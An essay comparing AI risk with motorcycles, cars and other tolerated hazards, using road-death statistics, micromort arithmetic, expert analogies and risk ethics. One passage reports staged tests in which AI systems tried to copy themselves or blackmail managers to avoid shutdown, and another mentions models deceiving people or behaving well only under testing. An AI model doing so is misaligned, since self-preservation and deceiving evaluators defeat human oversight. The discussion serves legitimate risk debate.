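# Comparing AI with motorcycles and other dangerous products: accepted risk, harm to others and public judgement

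## Accepted risk, imposed risk and whom motorcycles harm

People often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with dangerous things that society already allows, such as motorcycles, cars and power tools, usually to argue that governments and the public should treat AI the same way. Whether the argument works depends heavily on a distinction much older than AI, between dangers that people choose to accept and dangers that they do not.

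The public's tolerance of motorcycles is surprising if you look only at their death rate. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)'s yearly fact sheet *Motorcycles* (2026) gives 28.00 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on motorcycles in 2024, almost 27 times the rate of 1.05 in passenger cars. Motorcycles covered 0.7 percent of the miles Americans drove that year, and motorcyclists made up 16 percent of the people who died on the roads. Yet motorcycles are legal everywhere in the country, and only 17 states and the District of Columbia require every rider to wear a helmet, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024 Motorcycles and ATVs* (2026). Many people also admire them. Even NHTSA's safety page for riders mentions the "exhilaration of cruising the open road".

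Suppose a town learned that a factory's fumes gave each resident a tenth of a rider's yearly chance of dying. The residents would be furious, and few people would think them unreasonable. The size of the risk can't explain why people object more to the fumes, since the rider's risk is ten times larger. The most obvious difference is that the rider chose the danger and the residents did not, but the two cases also differ in who gets hurt, who profits and who can escape the danger. "He chose it" may therefore be shorthand for several of these differences.

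### Terms, and a unit for small risks

An *accepted risk* is one taken by a person who chose the activity and could have declined it. An *imposed risk* is one that one party's activity places on people who did not choose it. Older studies call these "voluntary" and "involuntary" risk. A courier who will lose his job unless he rides a motorcycle only partly fits the first definition, because he chose to ride but could not easily have declined.

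A *third party*, or bystander, is a person harmed by a product who neither made nor used it, such as a pedestrian whom a motorcycle hits. Economists use a wider term, *externality*, for any cost of an activity that falls on people who had no part in the decision to undertake it. A rider who crashes alone into a tree injures no third party, but his hospital bill is still an externality if taxpayers cover it.

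For comparing risks of very different sizes, a convenient unit is the *micromort*, a one-in-a-million chance of death. Converting a road death rate takes one step. A rate of 28 deaths per 100 million miles is 0.28 deaths per million miles, so each mile on a motorcycle carries 0.28 micromorts. For a year's travel of 3,000 miles:

- by motorcycle, 3,000 × 0.28 = 840 micromorts, or about 1 chance in 1,200 of dying
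- by car, 3,000 × 0.0105 = about 32 micromorts, or about 1 chance in 32,000

A motorcyclist takes on one micromort of risk in under four miles, and a car occupant in about 95. Riding 3,000 miles a year is a little more than typical, since NHTSA's totals work out at about 2,400 miles a year for each registered motorcycle. Someone who rode 3,000 miles a year for forty years would have roughly a 1 in 30 chance of dying on the motorcycle if the 2024 death rate held throughout.

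These figures are rough, because the official rates count deaths among everyone aboard but divide by the miles the vehicle travels, and cars carry more passengers. Counting only deaths of the person at the controls gives about 800 micromorts for the motorcyclist and 24 for the car driver, which raises the ratio from 27 to about 34. US statistics also class SUVs, pickups and vans as "light trucks" rather than "passenger cars", and their occupants die at a lower rate than car occupants (0.63 per 100 million miles).

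The average also combines very different riders, which matters more for the question of choice. Of the riders who died in 2024, 26 percent were over the legal alcohol limit. Among all riders in fatal crashes, 37 percent were speeding and 35 percent had no valid motorcycle licence. A sober, licensed rider who keeps to the speed limit presumably faces a risk well under 840 micromorts, but working out how far under would require knowing how many of the miles such riders cover, which crash records don't show. Unlike the factory's neighbours, a rider chooses whether to take the risk and has some control over how large it is.

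Micromorts also leave out who bears the risk. The expected number of deaths is the same whether one willing rider takes on 840 micromorts or 840 unwilling neighbours are exposed to one each.

### Who dies when a motorcycle or a car crashes

Of the 6,228 people who died on motorcycles in the United States in 2024, 5,950 were riders (the people steering) and 278 were passengers. The passengers' risk is hard to classify as accepted or imposed, because they chose to get on but somebody else chose the speed and the route. Nearly nine in ten of the passengers who died were women, according to IIHS, while 96 percent of the riders who died were men. The passengers had also worn helmets less often than the riders.

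People inside other vehicles seldom die in collisions with motorcycles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* reports that in two-vehicle crashes between a motorcycle and a car, light truck or large truck in 2023, 3,391 motorcyclists and 41 occupants of the other vehicles died, a ratio of more than 80 to 1.

This is the usual reason for calling the motorcycle a danger only to its rider, but that claim needs two qualifications. The first is that a person can accept a risk that someone else creates. About 65 percent of motorcyclist deaths in 2024 were in crashes with at least one other vehicle, and in 45 percent of the fatal two-vehicle crashes the other vehicle was turning left while the motorcycle went straight on or overtook. These records don't settle fault in each case, but a good part of the risk a rider accepts is exposure to other people's driving.

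The other qualification is that motorcycles endanger pedestrians. In *How does mode of travel affect risks posed to other road users?*, Aldred, Johnson and colleagues (2020) used police records of road deaths in England from 2005 to 2015, excluding motorways. They assigned each death to another vehicle in the collision, choosing the largest if there were several of different sizes, and divided the totals by the distance each type of vehicle had travelled. Motorcycles were linked to 7.6 deaths of other road users per billion kilometres, compared with 3.3 for cars and 17.1 for lorries. On urban roads, 135 of the 173 people whose deaths the study linked to motorcycles were pedestrians.

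Per kilometre, a motorcycle was more than twice as deadly to others as a car. The method does not account for blame, so a pedestrian who ran out in front of a motorcycle counts the same as one whom a speeding rider hit at a crossing. That is a reasonable way to count when the question is who bears the risk. Motorcycles accounted for only 330 deaths of other people over the eleven years, against 9,601 for cars and taxis, mainly because there was so little motorcycling.

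The American figures fit this better than the 41 deaths alone suggest. Motorcycles covered about 20 billion miles in 2023 and cars about 1,043 billion, according to NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*. Per billion miles travelled, motorcycles killed about 2.0 occupants of cars and trucks in two-vehicle crashes, while cars killed about 2.5. The comparison is uncertain because the motorcycle rate is based on only 41 deaths, but it doesn't support the idea that motorcycles are harmless to people in other vehicles.

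The pattern of deaths is different for cars. In 2024, NHTSA counted 8,123 drivers and 2,538 passengers among those killed in passenger cars. The dead included 288 children under 15, and an adult had almost always made the choice to travel by car for them. In single-vehicle crashes that year, cars killed 1,988 pedestrians and light trucks killed 2,990, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026), which does not list motorcycles separately.

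| Who died | Crashes counted | Involving a motorcycle | Involving a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's own rider or driver | All, 2024 | 5,950 | 8,123 |
| The vehicle's own passengers | All, 2024 | 278 | 2,538 |
| People in another car, light truck or large truck | Two-vehicle, 2023 | 41 | 2,572 |
| People on another motorcycle | Two-vehicle, 2023 | 92 | 1,056 |
| Pedestrians | Single-vehicle, 2024 | No separate figure | 1,988 |

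The columns don't add up to a total because the rows overlap. For example, a driver who dies in a collision between two cars is the user of one car and a victim of the other. On the road, most people who bear risk from other vehicles also impose some, but not all do. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) lists 8,553 of the 39,254 people who died on US roads in 2024, more than a fifth, as pedestrians, cyclists and others who were not in or on a moving motor vehicle.

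As a rough comparison, applying the English rates to the same 3,000 miles, a year of motorcycling would put 840 micromorts on the people aboard and spread about 37 across everyone else, compared with 32 and about 16 for a year of driving. These figures mix two countries and different years, so the exact values are unreliable, but the contrast is too large to be an artefact. About 4 percent of the motorcycle's danger falls on other people, against about a third of the car's. Motorcycling looks like a private risk because the danger to the rider is so much greater than the danger to others, even though the danger to others is greater than a car's.

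### Five questions for any comparison

The crash figures suggest that "accepted or imposed?" is too coarse a question to ask about a whole product. Anyone who compares one hazard with another has to answer at least these:

1. Who chose the risk?
2. Who is hurt?
3. Who gains?
4. Who can withdraw?
5. How many people can be hurt at once?

For a motorcycle, the answer to the first four questions is mostly the rider. He decided to ride, and he is by far the most likely to die. He gets the pleasure and the cheap transport, while the manufacturer has already made its profit from the sale. If he changes his mind, he can sell the motorcycle. Because the benefit and nearly all of the danger fall on one adult, other people can let him decide whether the ride is worth the risk. Pedestrians are the exception, because they didn't choose the risk, gain little from a stranger's ride, and can avoid the danger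 only by staying off the streets. In 2024, 6,366 motorcycles were in fatal crashes and 6,228 motorcyclists died, so the typical fatal crash kills one person. The crashes are also separate events, so one rider's mistake in Ohio doesn't affect a rider in Texas.

With an AI product, different people may choose the risk, benefit from it and suffer the harm. Suppose a company trains a language model and sells access to it, a programmer uses the model to write booking software for a clinic, and a flaw in that software leaks a patient's medical records. The company chose to release the model and the programmer chose to use it. The patient, who is the one harmed, had no say in either decision and may never learn that an AI system was involved. The company earns revenue and the programmer saves time. The patient may also get a cheaper or quicker appointment, much as people who never drive benefit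 from ambulances and deliveries, but nobody asked her whether that was worth the risk.

Some AI users are much more like the motorcyclist. An adult who asks a chatbot for a training plan and injures himself by following it chose the tool and bore the harm. But anyone can see that a motorcycle offers no protection in a crash, whereas a chatbot's wrong answers can look exactly like its right ones. A choice made without a fair idea of the danger is weaker evidence that the person accepted it. The comparison may therefore hold for one use of a model and fail for another.

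The parties also differ in how easily they can withdraw. The programmer can cancel his subscription. The developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. The patient can change clinics if she knows there is a reason to, but the new clinic may well use similar software.

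The largest difference is probably in how many people one failure can affect. Many customers use the same AI model, so a flaw in it can appear in thousands of places at once, whereas a badly ridden motorcycle endangers only the people near it. Micromorts don't reflect this difference at all. If a million people each run an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, on average one of them dies, and the chance that all of them die is effectively zero. If a single event has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all million, each person still faces one micromort and the expected number of deaths is still one, but either nobody dies or everybody does. People who fear a catastrophe from AI have the second kind of risk in mind, and road statistics, which add up thousands of separate crashes, contain no examples of it.

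## How people compare AI with motorcycles, cars and tools

Writing about AI rarely compares it with motorcycles. The clearest example is one sentence in a 52-minute podcast, and the speaker was talking about who directs the machine, not about accidents. People who discuss AI's dangers usually compare it with cars, electricity, medicines, aircraft or nuclear reactors. Whatever product they choose, they tend to make one of three arguments: that a powerful tool needs a skilled operator, that society made dangerous machines safe by using them, or that adults may take their own risks. An objection that refutes one of these arguments may not apply to the others.

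The choice of comparison can also affect the law. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, listed 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…* (2023), a review of the literature. He described five stages at which analogies influence policy, from a technology's invention to judges' rulings, and gathered cases in which the choice of analogy changed how governments regulated the internet. Maas wanted policymakers to keep using analogies but to notice the assumptions that come with them. For example, legislators will probably ask about licences and crash records if they think of AI as a vehicle, but for trials before anyone sells it if they think of it as a medicine.

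The metaphors ordinary people use for AI also correlate with their attitudes towards it. In *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans and found 20 common types, which helped predict how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. This doesn't show that metaphors shape attitudes, because people may well pick a metaphor to suit an opinion they already hold.

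### A powerful tool needs a skilled operator

Apple co-founder Steve Jobs called the computer a bicycle for the mind. In February 2023 the programmer Simon Willison (2023) suggested on Mastodon that generative AI tools were more like electric bicycles. He said they boost a person's natural abilities, take some learning, can seem a bit like cheating, and are dangerous to careless users. In *A Motorcycle for the Mind*, the investor Naval Ravikant (2026) compared AI with a motorcycle. He said that a bicycle needs someone's legs to pedal it, and that even if AI is a motorcycle, "you still need someone to ride it".

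Neither man set out a formal argument, but the one that people usually draw from such images goes like this:

- A tool does nothing until a person directs it, so any harm comes from the user's carelessness, malice or lack of skill.
- AI is a tool.
- Therefore the way to prevent harm from AI is to have skilled, careful and well-meaning users.

Ravikant worries about "unaligned humans with AI" rather than unaligned AI, which acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it. He compares a malicious AI to a dog whose owner trained it to attack, and advises anxious people to learn how the technology works.

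The argument fits a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write convincing emails. It fits less well when the AI does most of the work unsupervised. In the same podcast, Ravikant describes asking an AI coding tool for an application and only commenting while it plans, writes and tests the whole program, so the user chooses what to build but does little to direct the work.

AI may also act of its own accord, which a motorcycle cannot do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, told a conference in Munich about staged tests in which researchers gave AI systems a reason to misbehave. According to The New World's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, he said that the systems would try to copy themselves or blackmail managers to avoid being switched off.

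Even users with complete control can hurt other people. An expert rider can still hit a pedestrian, and an attack dog bites somebody other than its owner. Ravikant doesn't mention bystanders when he talks about the motorcycle, but Willison does in what he calls a more cynical version of his own comparison. In that version AI tools are electric scooters, which companies rushed to market and dumped in cities around the world, "loved by some and a menace to others". A scooter takes about as much skill to ride as an electric bicycle, but the scooter version adds a company that takes too little care and a public that has to live with the result.

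### Society made cars safe by using them

The argument from history has more steps:

- Cars and electricity killed many people when they were new, and society allowed them anyway.
- Decades of use showed what was going wrong, and people learned to make them much safer.
- AI resembles cars and electricity in the ways that matter.
- Therefore society should put AI to use and correct the problems as they appear.

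The patient advocate who blogs as e-Patient Dave (2024) defended comparing AI with cars, as he had done at a meeting. He also compared it with electricity, which killed people in new ways and took decades of regulations and building codes to bring under control. According to an article in Fortune (2026), regulators should pay more attention to how AI systems behave in the real world and less to how companies build them or how they score on tests.

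Nate Wittasek, a fire protection engineer, is more cautious. In *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning* (2026), he asks readers to imagine an inventor offering a machine that will kill about 39,000 Americans a year, 7,000 of them pedestrians. Anyone would refuse, he says, yet nearly everyone has accepted the car. He credits the idea to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who asked law students whether they would let a malevolent god make life more pleasant in exchange for a thousand young lives a year, chosen at random. Nearly all refused. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the car, which was killing about 55,000 Americans a year when he wrote the story down in 1985.

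Wittasek contrasts how companies introduced AI with how they introduced earlier products. They sold cars, aeroplanes and electric light on their benefits, and the fear came later, from bereaved families, newspapers, judges and insurers. But in May 2023, the heads of three of the largest AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Wittasek does not argue that AI should be allowed to follow the same path as the earlier products, and he says he can't tell whether the warnings about AI are right. Calabresi's question doesn't clearly favour the car either, because a student who refuses the god's gift and then notices its resemblance to the car could reasonably decide that society has been too relaxed about driving.

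The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed version of the historical argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly and high-stakes uses demand reliability. That would give society time to respond to problems. But they don't think use alone makes a technology safe. They point out that in the early decades of the car, people did not regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility. They list steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation as industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety, and say that such races end when regulation makes companies bear the cost.

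Narayanan and Kapoor's best modern example is the self-driving car. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, became the industry leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and shut down. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that good safety practices helped cause commercial success, partly because regulators can revoke a company's licence. But four companies, including Tesla, are a small sample, and better technology could have made Waymo both safer and more successful.

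Narayanan and Kapoor also give social media as a counterexample. Investigators can usually tell which vehicle failed in a road crash, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms have done. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that some uses of AI will be like transport in this respect and others like social media. This seriously limits learning from accidents, because people can't learn from an accident they never trace to its cause.

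People who want stricter rules for AI use the same history. *Towards guardrails, not guidelines*, by the AI company Imbue, cites the car in support of binding laws. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) reports that Russell used the example of electricity at an online event in January 2026. He said early domestic wiring caused so many fires and electrocutions that insurers set up a laboratory to certify electrical products, and that far fewer people would have adopted electricity without the laboratory. Russell and e-Patient Dave both cite these deaths, but Russell wants certification to come first this time.

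The comparison with cars depends mainly on the claim that AI resembles cars in the ways that matter. Society could learn from car crashes because each one was small, but if an AI failure killed everyone, there would be no one left to improve the design. Russell compares advanced AI to an aeroplane that carries the whole world, never lands and has never had a test flight. In Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he recounts that the head of one leading AI company privately told him a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl was the best anyone could hope for, because it would push governments to regulate.

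### Adults may take their own risks

The motorcycle fits this argument best:

- A competent adult may run a serious risk if he understands it and it falls mainly on him.
- The risk of using AI falls mainly on the user, who understands it.
- Therefore governments should not stop adults from using AI.

Hardly anyone makes this argument explicitly about AI. The closest version appears in discussions of drug approval, a popular model for AI regulation because drug companies must show that their products are safe before selling them. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* introduces a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball about whether to ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The introduction says patients should have a "Right to Try" medicines that might save their lives, and for that reason expresses dislike for the idea of an AI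 regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, though it leaves open accepting one if nothing better is available.

A dying patient who takes an unproven drug risks mainly her own life. Only some uses of AI put the risk mainly on the user, so the second premise can't be true of AI as a whole.

Motorcycle Colorado, a website for riders, says of the risks of riding, "We all know this and we accept it." The same site carries a statement on behalf of the AMA, a riders' association, that makers of self-driving cars should have to prove that their technology detects every road user, including motorcycles, in all situations before it is allowed on the road. These positions are consistent because riders choose to ride a motorcycle but have no say in the software of the cars around them. The motorcyclist is also a third party whom AI might injure in Lee (2024), *What the AI safety movement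 can learn from the self-driving industry*, which opens with a survey question about whether a self-driving car may avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall.

### The reply that AI risk is imposed

The main reply to all these comparisons is that the people who would suffer most from AI's failures never agreed to the risk. In February 2026, Russell told the news agency AFP that governments were allowing companies to "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Courthouse News, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). A person who plays Russian roulette alone accepts the risk, but Russell said in a 2025 podcast interview that the companies were putting the gun to other people's heads without permission, in the hope of becoming incredibly rich (The Diary Of CEO, *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*).

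Russell also thinks the odds are worse than in actual Russian roulette. One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives about a 17 percent chance of death, and he cites an estimate of up to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. This comparison may overstate what Amodei said. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as putting a 25 percent chance on things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive.

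Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, made the same charge when he resigned on 8 September 2026, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". "No other human activity poses this level of danger," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he complained that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it fake.

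Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Axios wrote that almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. If anything, the comparison is too mild, because travellers can decline to board an aircraft but people cannot opt out of a risk of human extinction.

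Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent chance of death over ten years equals 100,000 micromorts, compared with about 8,400 for riding a motorcycle 3,000 miles a year over the same period. If the estimate is right, everyone alive faces about twelve times the motorcyclist's risk, including babies and people who have never used a computer. The staff of AI companies face it too, and they have at least partly accepted it. Philosophers disagree about when people may expose others to danger without their consent, but few would say it is enough that those creating the danger are willing to face it themselves.

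### Russell's arithmetic and Price's rule

Russell tries to work out how small the risk from AI would have to be. In The Diary Of A CEO he reasons as follows:

1. Society accepts about a 1 in 1 million chance per year that a nuclear plant will melt down, and the best plants reach 1 in 10 million.
2. Extinction is much worse than a meltdown, so the tolerable chance of it must be much smaller.
3. Nature already imposes some risk of extinction. Russell puts the risk from giant asteroids at roughly 1 in 500 million per year.
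4. He settles on 1 in 100 million per year as the most that AI should add.
5. The companies' chief executives put the risk at 25 percent, which is 0.25 ÷ 0.00000001 = 25 million times too high.

Russell himself said only that they were off by "multiple millions". The last step compares a yearly limit with an estimate that has no time period, so it needs correcting. If the 25 percent is spread evenly over ten years, the yearly chance is about 2.8 percent, or 2.8 million times the limit. Over fifty years, it is about 0.57 percent, or 570,000 times the limit. The gap is smaller than Russell's figures suggest but still very large.

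He has given different numbers on other occasions:

| Account | Tolerated meltdown risk per year | Tolerable extinction risk per year | Risk from AI | Russell's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Diary Of A CEO | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 25% | "Multiple millions" |
| The New World | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 10% | 10 million |
| Whitworth | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | None given with the sum | 100,000 to 1 million |

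The factors in Whitworth's interview imply a risk from AI of 1 in 1,000, far below the estimates of 10 to 25 percent that the same article attributes to technology executives.

The weakest step is from "much smaller" to 1 in 100 million, because that figure is Russell's judgement of what is reasonable and he has not derived it from nuclear safety. He says that Chernobyl may have killed tens of thousands of people indirectly. If the true figure were 40,000, extinction would be about 200,000 times worse. If the tolerable probability should fall in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit would then be 1 in 200 billion. In the podcast, Russell first suggested 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 1 trillion, and he moved to a looser limit after considering asteroids.

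A limit of a 1 in 100 million chance of death, or 0.01 micromorts, is still very strict for each individual. A motorcyclist who rides 3,000 miles a year accepts 84,000 times as much risk. Only two features of the AI risk could justify such a difference: it is imposed on people, and everyone would die together.

Nuclear operators also show that they meet their limit by analysing each component and its backups mathematically. Russell says they have cut the risk of a meltdown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 since the early plants. AI companies say they don't know how to do this analysis for their systems. In the session that Stellar Moments summarised, Russell replied that people would react badly to that excuse for power stations, medicines, buildings or aeroplanes. He wants developers to prove safety before release, with looser limits for lesser harms. According to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned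 to calculate threat of super intelligence*, Tegmark similarly wants companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist who assessed the chance that the first atomic bomb test would set off a runaway reaction.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price proposes that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He takes a rough number from aviation, where about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year give a risk of about 1 in 10 million per flight. Price offers this as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. The figure doesn't apply neatly to AI, since it is a risk per flight rather than per year, and the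 passengers chose to fly.

Price's rule depends on one kind of mistake being worse than the other, not on that number or on who chose the risk. An emergency department sends many healthy people for heart tests so that it misses as few heart attacks as possible. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to dismiss the risk of extinction from AI needs much stronger evidence than someone who wants to investigate it. A person could accept this reasoning and support a great deal of safety research without agreeing that developers must prove the risk is below 1 in 100 million before they release anything.

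### Doubts about extinction and the cost of delay

Some critics reject the premise that AI might kill everyone. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the real counterargument is about how the debate is framed, not about probabilities. In his view, the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and journalists have assumed that the people who build the technology must know best. Calling a product dangerous because it is so brilliant also flatters its makers.

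If Ball is right, the 25 percent in Russell's calculation is very weak evidence of the actual risk. Russell partly agrees, calling it a "seat of the pants guess". But even if the executives believe in the risk for bad reasons, that isn't evidence that the risk is tiny. Their guesses would have to be too high by a factor of at least hundreds of thousands for the risk to meet Russell's limit. Self-interest is also a poor explanation for some of the warnings. Ball himself mentions Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prize-winning AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and who called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

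Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also expect organisations to test AI in minor roles before trusting it with major ones, so that a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail early. They acknowledge that some AI models have already behaved deceptively, but regard this as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix. Whether developers can do so is probably the most important disagreement here, because early tests offer little protection against a system that behaves well only during testing.

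The other answer is that holding AI back also harms people. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restrictions could leave defenders without the AI they need to find flaws in critical software, while determined attackers train their own. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies could also concentrate power. If AI speeds up medical research, a delay would mean that some people die of diseases it would have helped to cure, and like the public in the race to develop AI, those patients didn't consent.

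Russell told The Diary Of A CEO that he would accept a fifty-year pause to make AI safe. If advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the pause would lead to 50 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Among the 8 billion people now alive, the expected number of lives saved would exceed 50 million if the pause lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate could easily believe that it would, but someone who thinks the risk is already below 0.6 percent could not, because even eliminating that risk would save fewer than 50 million lives in expectation.

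Without a risk of extinction, Russell's factor of millions has no basis, but AI would still differ from a motorcycle because many of its risks fall on people who never accepted them. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, in the magazine Current Affairs, argues that AI risks many kinds of catastrophic harm whether or not it threatens the species. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt the extinction scenarios, worry more about job losses, discrimination and mass surveillance. Most people who lose a job or come under surveillance because of AI will not have chosen the system responsible.

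## Ethical arguments about putting other people at risk

The usual philosophical defence of the motorcyclist comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that society may interfere with an adult's conduct only to prevent harm to other people, which is now called the harm principle. In chapter four, *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, he gives society jurisdiction over any conduct that damages other people's interests. He wants perfect freedom for conduct that affects nobody else, or "needs not affect them unless they like", provided that everyone concerned is an adult of ordinary understanding.

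A man who rides alone on an empty road clearly passes Mill's test, and so does an adult who chooses to ride as his passenger. But real roads have other people on them, and at the English death rates, a year of motorcycling exposes everyone else to a total of about 37 micromorts. Spread evenly over a city of a million people, that is about a 1 in 27 billion chance of death for each resident. Mill gives no figure for how large a chance of harm counts as harm. Even if this one counts, he says only that people may then discuss whether interfering with the rider would promote the general welfare.

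### Paralysis or sacrifice

Suppose a factory's fumes expose each resident of a city of one million people to one micromort a year, about the risk of travelling 95 miles by car. On average one resident dies of the fumes each year, though in about 37 percent of years nobody does. Someone who lives in the city for 80 years has a 1 in 12,500 chance of dying from the fumes.

One possible rule is that nobody may put another person at any risk without permission. The factory would need permission from a million people, and a single refusal would close it. The rule would also forbid driving. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that you could veto your neighbour's car and he could veto your coal fire, resulting in "a society of stalemates". Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

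The opposite rule is to add up all the gains and harms. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, an illustrative figure close to the one American regulators use, then each micromort costs $10 and the factory's fumes cost $10 million a year. The factory should run if it produces more than that. The total is the same whether the gains go to a million residents or to one shareholder, and whether the risk is spread over the city or falls entirely on one person who is certain to die. It also doesn't matter who chose the danger. The reference article *Risk Ethics* describes this as a general feature of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences. Utilitarians draw no basic moral line between taking a risk yourself and exposing someone else to it.

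Hansson gives a case in which minimising expected deaths seems harsh. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and only one repairman can fix it. If he goes in, he has a 90 percent chance of dying. The alternative is to release the gas over 10,000 people nearby, each of whom would then have a 0.1 percent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if he doesn't. Hansson argues that a rational person could still refuse to send him in, because it would be unfair to him. But refusing adds about nine expected deaths, and many people who would not order him in would at least want someone to ask whether he was willing.

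Hansson also thinks that adding up expected harms works best for frequent, small accidents. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 to 300 a year, about 100 more people will actually survive each year, because good and bad luck even out over many accidents. This can't happen with a single event such as a nuclear war.

### Calabresi's gift

Guido Calabresi's story about a god who wants a thousand lives a year tests whether people really accept this kind of calculation. In his own account, reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010), he asked his students to imagine that they were president, or in control of the legal system, and could have any gift they liked, "as idealistic, or as obscene, or as greedy as you wish". At first the only limit was that the gift could not save lives, and he later removed that limit.

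The size of the risk can't explain the students' refusal. The United States had roughly 240 million people in 1985, so the god was asking for about 4 micromorts per person per year, compared with about 230 for the 55,000 deaths that Calabresi attributed to the car.

The students could also have pointed out that the god intends his victims to die, whereas drivers mostly try not to kill anyone. Many of the people who die in cars were driving them, and nearly everyone gets some use out of cars. These are good reasons for treating the two cases differently, but they are weakest for a pedestrian who doesn't drive, whose position is quite close to that of the god's victims. The story suggests that people who accept cars don't believe that a big enough benefit justifies any number of deaths, so they need some other justification for road deaths. It doesn't prove that societies should give up cars.

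Calabresi thought that society holds two beliefs it cannot reconcile, that life is beyond price and that some accidents are worth having. One of his examples was the Mont Blanc tunnel, which shortened the journey from Rome to Paris, with about one death expected per kilometre. In *Pricelessness and Life*, Keating (2005) accepts that societies must trade lives against other goods but denies that they must do so at market prices. He thinks it is unfair to put anyone's life in significant danger for trivial gains to others, however many people benefit, and that only something comparable in value to life can justify the danger.

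Keating finds this idea in American safety laws that require companies to reduce certain risks as far as is feasible, meaning until doing more would threaten the activity's long-run survival. Suppose a filter that halves the factory's fumes costs $8 million a year and prevents half a death a year, a benefit valued at $5 million. The filter would fail a cost-benefit test, but a feasibility rule would require it if the factory could afford it.

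But that rule applies only to significant risks, and it is unclear whether one micromort a year is significant. According to Hansson, the most common proposals for the level at which a risk of death starts to matter are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million. The risk from the factory is within both limits for a single year but exceeds both over an 80-year life.

### Forbidding a risk or paying for it

Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, pictured a person's rights as a boundary around him and asked whether others may cross it if they pay for the damage. He thought some acts should be forbidden even with compensation, because people fear them. If a stranger tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will probably spend the month afraid. A society that allowed assault at a price would also frighten many people who were never attacked,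 and nobody would compensate them for their fear.

One micromort from a factory frightens hardly anyone. For acts that only might harm someone, Nozick listed three possible policies:

- forbid the act and punish it, even if nobody is hurt
- allow it if the person responsible compensates those who are actually harmed
- allow it if he compensates everyone who was exposed, harmed or not

The first policy closes the factory. Compensating everyone exposed means paying each resident $10 a year, or $10 million in total, plus the cost of making a million payments. Compensating only the victims means paying $10 million per death, which also averages $10 million a year, but the victims would not be alive to receive it. Nozick answered that a resident could sell in advance the right to the money due on her death. A buyer would pay at most $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of $10 million, so she would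 get roughly what the factory would have paid her if it had compensated everyone.

Fumes raise a further difficulty because nobody can tell who the victims are. In a city of a million, about 9,000 people die every year, and chance alone moves the total up or down by about 100, so one extra death could not be detected in the total. Hansson describes a substance that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10.0 to 10.5 percent. It gives about five of them cancer, but no study of the group could distinguish the effect from chance.

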